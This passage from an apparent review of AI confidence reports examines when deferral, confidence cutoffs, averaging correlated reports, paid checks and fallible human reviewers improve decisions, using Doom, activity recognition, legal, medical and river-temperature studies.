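AUROC and Brier scores describe a confidence report, but users care about the results of using it to make decisions. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested this in the video game Doom. Small, fast decision models chose commands such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. For the least confident 30% of decisions, a slower reasoning model, Qwen3.6, chose instead. A rule-based program defined the right command for 600 situations from 42 games.

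| Fast model | AUROC | Right alone | Right after deferring 30% | Gain over deferring at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, decision version | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 points |

Using confidence to choose which decisions to defer gave no benefit for the two most accurate models. Across nine models, each tested with two orderings of the options, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random deferral was 0.87. These 18 cases are not independent, but the pattern fits the theory, since deferral can help only to the extent that confidence reports separate better decisions from worse ones.

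Bailo then used half of the games to choose the fast model and the share of decisions to defer, and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 500 random splits. The combination still beat random deferral by 13 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18. But it beat the better of the two models working alone by only 5 points, with an interval from −12 to 11, so it was not clearly more accurate than the best blind choice. It matched the reasoning model while using it for a fraction of the decisions, which is worthwhile if the reasoning is slow or expensive.

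In live play, the reasoning model was so slow that its plans were typically for a scene 9 to 29 seconds old. No version reached the level's exit. When a fixed instruction to explore replaced the reasoning, the player covered as much ground but died more often.

#### Accuracy and the choice of cutoff

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested how accurate a model must be before its confidence is useful. They trained the same kind of model to recognise human activities in three datasets, using between 5% and 70% of the training data. Confidence reliably ranked mistakes below correct answers only once accuracy reached about 33% on one dataset, 58% on the second and 70% on the third. Below these levels, the ranking was weak and changed between training runs.

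These thresholds don't carry over to other systems. One of the decision models in Bailo's test was right on 29% of the commands, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.83. The model in the conjecture study succeeded about a tenth of the time and still rated its successes higher on average than its failures.

The choice of confidence measure hardly mattered above the thresholds. Gaus and colleagues compared seven measures, from simple functions of the model's output probabilities to the combined output of three models. When set to accept the same share of cases, the measures agreed with the standard one on at least 97.8% of decisions in one dataset. The confidence cutoff had a much larger effect. Acting only on the most confident 10% of cases reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. In a simulation of a robot moving through a narrow passage, loosening the cutoff raised collisions from 7%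 to 35% of runs.

The seven measures all used the same model's output probabilities, so this result doesn't contradict the large differences between stated confidence and internal readings. It suggests that refining one source may not help much until the cutoff is right.

Gaus and colleagues set the cutoff by minimising the loss from errors plus the loss from deferring. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of an error is at most the loss from deferring divided by the loss from an error. This ratio is the tolerance q. If a collision is 20 times as bad as waiting, q is 5%. Lei and colleagues derive a similar rule for answering questions. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an unnecessary refusal loses C points, the tolerance is (1 + C)/(1 + L). With L = 29 and C = 2, the model should answer if its chance of error is at most 10%.

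#### How many cases a system accepts

A system's high accuracy on the cases it decides without human review can make it look better than it is if it decides few cases that way. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested a system from the legal AI company JudicialMind that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. After tuning, the system's accuracy on the cases it decided without human review rose from 85.9% to 96.8%.

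The tuned system's wrong decisions that escaped review made up 0.5% of all cases. Given its accuracy on the cases it accepted, this implies that it decided only about one case in six by itself. The court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been more accurate than the untuned system was on the cases it accepted. A fair test has to report the share of cases the system accepts and compare its accuracy with that of always predicting a violation.

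### When the tasks differ from those tested

The best response to a confidence report can change even when the report's accuracy does not. On the two-span bridge, a reading of "short" from the indicator that is right 75% of the time justifies relying on the AI when 20% of tasks fall on short spans. If that share drops to 10%, more of the "short" readings come from long spans, so the expected error after such a reading rises from 0.90 to 1.08 and the user should no longer rely on the AI.

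The mix of tasks also affects how informative a report is. The confidence of the base version of Laya had an AUROC of 0.89 over all situations in Doom, but only 0.52 among situations of the same kind. It was high for fights and doors, which the model handled well, and low for exits, which it handled badly. Within each kind, it was barely better than chance at separating right decisions from wrong ones, so it would be of almost no use to someone who used the model only for fights.

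*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes a similar difference for language models. Qwen3-8B's token certainty was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 87% of pairs when the answers were to different questions, but in only 63% when they were to the same question. Token certainty mostly distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, and is much less useful for picking the best of several attempts at the same question.

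Small changes in presentation can also matter. When Bailo shuffled the order of the options, the AUROC of the base version of Laya fell from 0.89 to 0.72.

A correction for overconfidence may not transfer between tasks either. GPT-5.6 Sol was far too confident about the financial documents, but its average confidence of 64% almost matched its accuracy of 63% in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of attributing written answers to authors of different ages. In the same test, Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average confidence was 67%. A user who had learned from the financial documents to take Fable 5's reports almost literally would have rejected many good answers.

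Internal readings also need retesting, because the probes that produce them are trained on marked answers to particular kinds of questions. Alves and Vermeersch found that their probe transferred only modestly to six other sets of questions, although it remained the best of their methods. In the tests by Sarfati and colleagues, the probe's calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.14 on questions from a news source absent from its training data. The stated confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B did worse on those questions, with a calibration error of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.59.

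Whether a model's confidence falls when the input gets worse depends on the kind of change. Gaus and colleagues removed half of the frames from recordings of activities and kept the confidence cutoff they had set on intact recordings. In one dataset, the error rate was 38.8% over all cases but 11.5% among those that met the cutoff, so the confidence reports were still useful for screening out errors.

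The models were also tested on activities absent from their training data, so every answer was bound to be wrong. Average confidence was nevertheless 74%, compared with 66% for familiar activities, because the new activities were mistaken for similar familiar ones. A confidence cutoff would have let through a larger share of these cases than of the ordinary ones.

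## Reducing the noise, improving the model or checking the output

Users can recover some of the welfare they lose to a noisy report by averaging several reports, using a better model, or paying to check outputs before relying on them. How much each helps depends on the user's tolerance.

### Averaging several reports

Averaging n reports with independent noise divides the noise variance by n. For a user whose tolerance is one standard deviation from the mean error (d = 1), a single report with τ = 2ω preserves about 2% of the gain from seeing the true error. Averaging four such reports reduces τ to ω and preserves 30% of the gain.

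Reports on the same output rarely have independent noise. A question that makes a model overconfident once will probably do so again. Suppose a share γ of the noise variance is common to all reports. Averaging leaves that part untouched and divides only the rest by n, so the noise variance of the average is

τ² · [γ + (1 − γ)/n].

The variance can't fall below γτ², however many reports the user collects. The table shows the share of the full gain that remains for d = 1 and τ = 2ω.

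| Number of reports | Independent noise | 10% common | 50% common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| 16 | 71% | 45% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 59% | 12% |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Here, n reports that have a fraction γ of their noise in common are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent reports, which never exceeds 1/γ. If half of the noise is common, four reports are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more reports never raises that number above two.

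A language model's repeated answers to a question share much of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. For the median model, 91% of the variance in error was common to all its answers to the same question. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by only 1.7%. Letting copies of a model discuss their answers reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

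Those figures describe errors in answers, but they matter for any confidence report based on agreement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

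Combining different kinds of report can help more than repeating one kind. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three open models, each run several times on 17 sets of questions. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Report | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
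| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence and agreement, two runs | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

This doesn't work everywhere. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a similar blend improved most measures for a DeepSeek model but worsened most for a Claude Sonnet model. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so neither result is reliable.

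### Improving the model

Gans compares the value of better coverage for a user who sees the true error and one who gets no report. When R is below 1, the user without a report doesn't use the AI, so a slight improvement is worth nothing to them. The user who sees the error gains even from a slight improvement, because more outputs fall below the tolerance. A perfect report and better coverage are therefore complements, since each makes the other more valuable. When R is above 1, the user without a report relies on every output and benefits from every improvement. The user who sees the error already avoids the worst outputs, so they benefit less when those outputs improve. This makes a perfect report and better coverage substitutes.

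Gans doesn't extend this comparison to noisy reports, but his model allows an inference about them. The table shows how much the payoff per task rises when coverage doubles, assuming that the noise shrinks in proportion to the errors, so that r stays at 0.5.

| Report | From R = 0.5 to R = 1 | From R = 1 to R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| Noisy (r = 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Exact | 0.16 | 0.22 |

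A noisy report still makes better coverage more valuable below R = 1 and less valuable above it. But doubling R from 0.5 to 1 is worth more with the noisy report than with the exact one, because at R = 0.5 the noisy report is nearly useless and the exact one already earns 0.18.

However, the noise may not shrink with the errors. If it stays the same size while the errors halve, r falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the first doubling adds only about 0.12. Better models don't necessarily give better reports. Rabanser and Papernot found that larger image classifiers came closer to the ideal ordering of their answers, but the reinforcement learning that Ma and colleagues studied raised accuracy while making stated confidence less informative.

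Where the model improves also matters. On the two-span bridge, a new pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span would leave 4-metre spans with an average error of 2/3. Every span would then be worth using, so the indicator would add nothing. Blind adoption would yield 0.40 per task, three times what a perfect indicator achieved on the old bridge. Adding the same number of pylons to the short spans instead would leave blind adoption at −0.10. Gans proves that one extra known point reduces the mean error most when it splits the longest gap in half.

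### Paying for a check

Suppose that a user who has seen the report can pay c to learn the true error before deciding. The check is useful only if it might change the decision. After the report, the error has an expected value m and, in the normal case, a standard deviation of σ = ω√(1 − r). The welfare formula applies to this remaining uncertainty just as it does to the original one, so the check is worth

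(σ/q) · L(|m − q|/σ).

The user should check the output if the value of checking exceeds c. This value is highest when m equals q, where the user is indifferent, and falls as m moves away from q in either direction and the decision becomes clearer. More noise leaves a larger σ, which makes a check more valuable at any given m. The table shows what a check is worth to the two paint buyers when τ = 1.5.

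| Report | Expected error m | Value of a check, q = 4 | Value of a check, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | under €0.01 | €8.46 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | €0.19 | €0.75 |
| 4 | 3.25 | €0.75 | €0.13 |
| 5.5 | 4 | €2.12 | €0.01 |
| 7 | 4.75 | €0.75 | under €0.01 |

The buyer with a tolerance of 1 should check the outputs with the lowest reported errors. Outputs with high reported errors are hardly worth checking, because this buyer will decline them anyway.

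The report also helps the buyer decide which outputs to check. If a check costs €0.50, the buyer with a tolerance of 4 should check the 31% of outputs with reports between about 3.5 and 7.5. The report and these checks together add €0.38 per room, compared with €0.19 for the report alone and €0.12, after costs, for checking every output without a report.

Without a report, all outputs have the same expected error, so the user checks either all of them or none. In Gans's model, a check is then worth the whole gain from knowing the error. This gain is largest at R = 1, where it is 0.34 of the payoff of an error-free output.

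A check that reveals whether an answer is right is worth more than V. If the chance of error after the report is p, the check saves p(1/q − 1) when the user would otherwise accept the answer and gains 1 − p when the user would otherwise decline it. With q = 0.2 and c = 0.1, it is worthwhile when p is between 2.5% and 90%. A fallible check is worthwhile over a narrower range. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that an imperfect check has value only at intermediate stakes, because whatever the result, the agent would act at lower stakes and abstain at higher ones.

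AI systems can misjudge whether a check is worth its cost. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) evaluated seven models on deciding when to test a collaborator before relying on it. In one scenario, six bought a test that cost more than its information was worth, raising the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262.

#### Informative reviews that change nothing

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) generalize this rule by proving that the value of consulting someone equals the expected gain from the decisions the consultation changes. They tested its consequences with an X-ray classifier and five radiologists, who looked for five conditions in 500 chest images.

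When both kinds of correct decision were equally valuable, a radiologist's reading tended to have more decision value in the cases where it improved the prediction more. The correlation across cases averaged 0.48 over the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Shah and colleagues then made correctly ruling out a condition five times as valuable as correctly finding it, which raised the probability needed for a positive decision from 50% to 83%. Few cases were near the new threshold, so the readings rarely changed the decision, although they were as informative as before. Only 7 of the 25 combinations still had any decision value. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, 97% had none.

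### Comparing the three for the paint buyers

The next table shows what each measure adds for a buyer who already has a report with τ = 1.5 and corrects for its noise.

| Measure | Added per room, q = 4 | Added per room, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A second report with independent noise | €0.14 | €0.55 |
| A better model, with every local error lower by 0.1 | €0.46 | €0.17 |
| The option of a check for €0.50 | €0.19 | €1.40 |

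The lenient buyer gains most from the better model, and the strict buyer gains most from the checks. A lower error helps a buyer only on the outputs they use, which are 92% of all outputs for the lenient buyer and 8% for the strict one. With an exact report, the same improvement would be worth €0.42 to the lenient buyer and €0.33 to the strict one. Without any report, it would be worth €0.50 to the lenient buyer and nothing to the strict one. The ranking depends on the prices, since neither buyer would check any outputs at €10 per check.

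Some tasks are also harder to check than others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking becomes the bottleneck as agents take on longer and more complex work, and that economic pressure leads firms to deploy unchecked outputs. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), small changes in ability or cost can abruptly switch a worker between doing the task alone, delegating it with checks and delegating it without any.

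### Paying for a better answer

Many AI systems offer a slower reasoning mode, which changes the output but doesn't reveal its error. Gans models this mode as one more piece of evidence about the right answer, with error variance ξ. Using it has a cost k and reduces the local error from V to Vξ/(V + ξ). The reduction grows with V, but so does the remaining error, which approaches ξ on the hardest tasks.

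Reasoning is better than the fast mode if its benefit, V²/(q(V + ξ)), exceeds k. With q = 4, k = 0.1 and ξ = 6, a user who sees V should use the fast mode when V is below 1.76, use reasoning when it is between 1.76 and 9, and decline when it is above 9, because reasoning then can't improve the output enough to match the outside option. If ξ were 3.6 or less, reasoning would be worth using even on the hardest tasks.

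A user who can't see V has to choose one mode for all tasks, so Gans finds that reasoning selectively is valuable only because errors vary. Noisy reports again fall between seeing V and not seeing it, and the model implies that noise makes reasoning more attractive relative to the fast mode. The benefit of reasoning rises faster than V, so uncertainty about V raises the average benefit. In this example, reasoning isn't quite worthwhile with a known error of 1.7, where the benefit is 0.094. If the error is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.9, the mean is still 1.7, but the average benefit is 0.123 and the user should choose reasoning.

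### Reviewers who make mistakes

In practice, a check often means handing the decision to a person, who can be wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, using a classifier that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set illustrative costs of 1 unit for a review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warm day.

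A prediction should go to a reviewer of accuracy a if

(chance of error) × (cost of that error) > 1 + (1 − a) × (expected cost of a reviewer's mistake).

With a perfect reviewer, this means reviewing a "safe" prediction when its chance of error exceeds 1% and a "too warm" prediction when it exceeds 33%. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold for "safe" predictions rises only to 1.4%, but "too warm" predictions should never be reviewed. A false alarm causes a loss of 3, while a reviewer who wrongly overturns a correct warning causes a loss of 100.

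Yu and colleagues compared a simple rule based on the classifier's confidence against a model that estimates the chance of error from six kinds of signal. The table assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Policy | Days reviewed | AUROC for errors | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, lower threshold for a warning | 0% | – | 0.596 |
| Six-signal estimate | 44% | 0.889 | 0.567 |
| Confidence rule | 31% | 0.869 | 0.416 |

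The six-signal estimate ranked errors better but cost more. At these costs, the decision depends on distinguishing a chance of error slightly below 1% from one slightly above it, and the estimator had learned from only 1,195 days. It beat the confidence rule on six of 12 other classifiers. The policy without review is also a useful baseline, because issuing more warnings alone achieves most of the saving over the unadjusted classifier, which would cost about 2.6 per day.

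Reviews raise accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the cases that go to review. The classifier was right on 93.05% of the cases that the six-signal policy selected. In simulations, reviewers with 90% accuracy reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. When reviewers were 70% accurate, a policy that assumed they were perfect cost 1.994 per day. Allowing for their mistakes reduced this to 1.563, still far above the cost of issuing more warnings.

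The simulated reviewers erred equally often on easy and hard days, but real reviewers may struggle on the same days as the classifier. If so, this common noise would make their overall accuracy overstate how much they can help.

Yu and colleagues also applied the classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A safeguard detected that the data were unfamiliar and sent all the days for review, at a cost of 1 per day. This policy had the lowest cost at eight stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. When exactly half of the days had to go to reviewers with 95% accuracy, the average cost was 1.773, compared with 1.865 without review.

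### Which cases to send first

If reviewers have time for only a few cases, they should start with those where the benefit of a review most exceeds its burden. Yu and colleagues show that, in that order, each additional review has no more net benefit than the one before it, and that reviewing should stop once the expected net benefit reaches zero. A fixed quota can force reviewers past that point. The burden of a review can also change from hour to hour, because capacity is limited and, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out, the burden of deferring a case depends on the state of the system. When many cases are waiting, only those closest to the cutoff may be worth adding to the queue.

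Some errors are also much easier to fix than others. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by multiplying the chance of an error by how fixable and how serious it is, then dividing by the cost of a review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144.

Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both caught about 40% of the wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors caught by ranking by review value, compared with about 43 of those caught by ranking by risk. Ranking by risk left 88% of the wrong answers uncorrected, and ranking by review value left 72%. Park and colleagues planted the errors and set by rule which ones were fixable, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real reviewers. Their count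 also excludes the benefit of withholding a wrong answer that nobody can correct, which is often all that a user with a good outside option needs.
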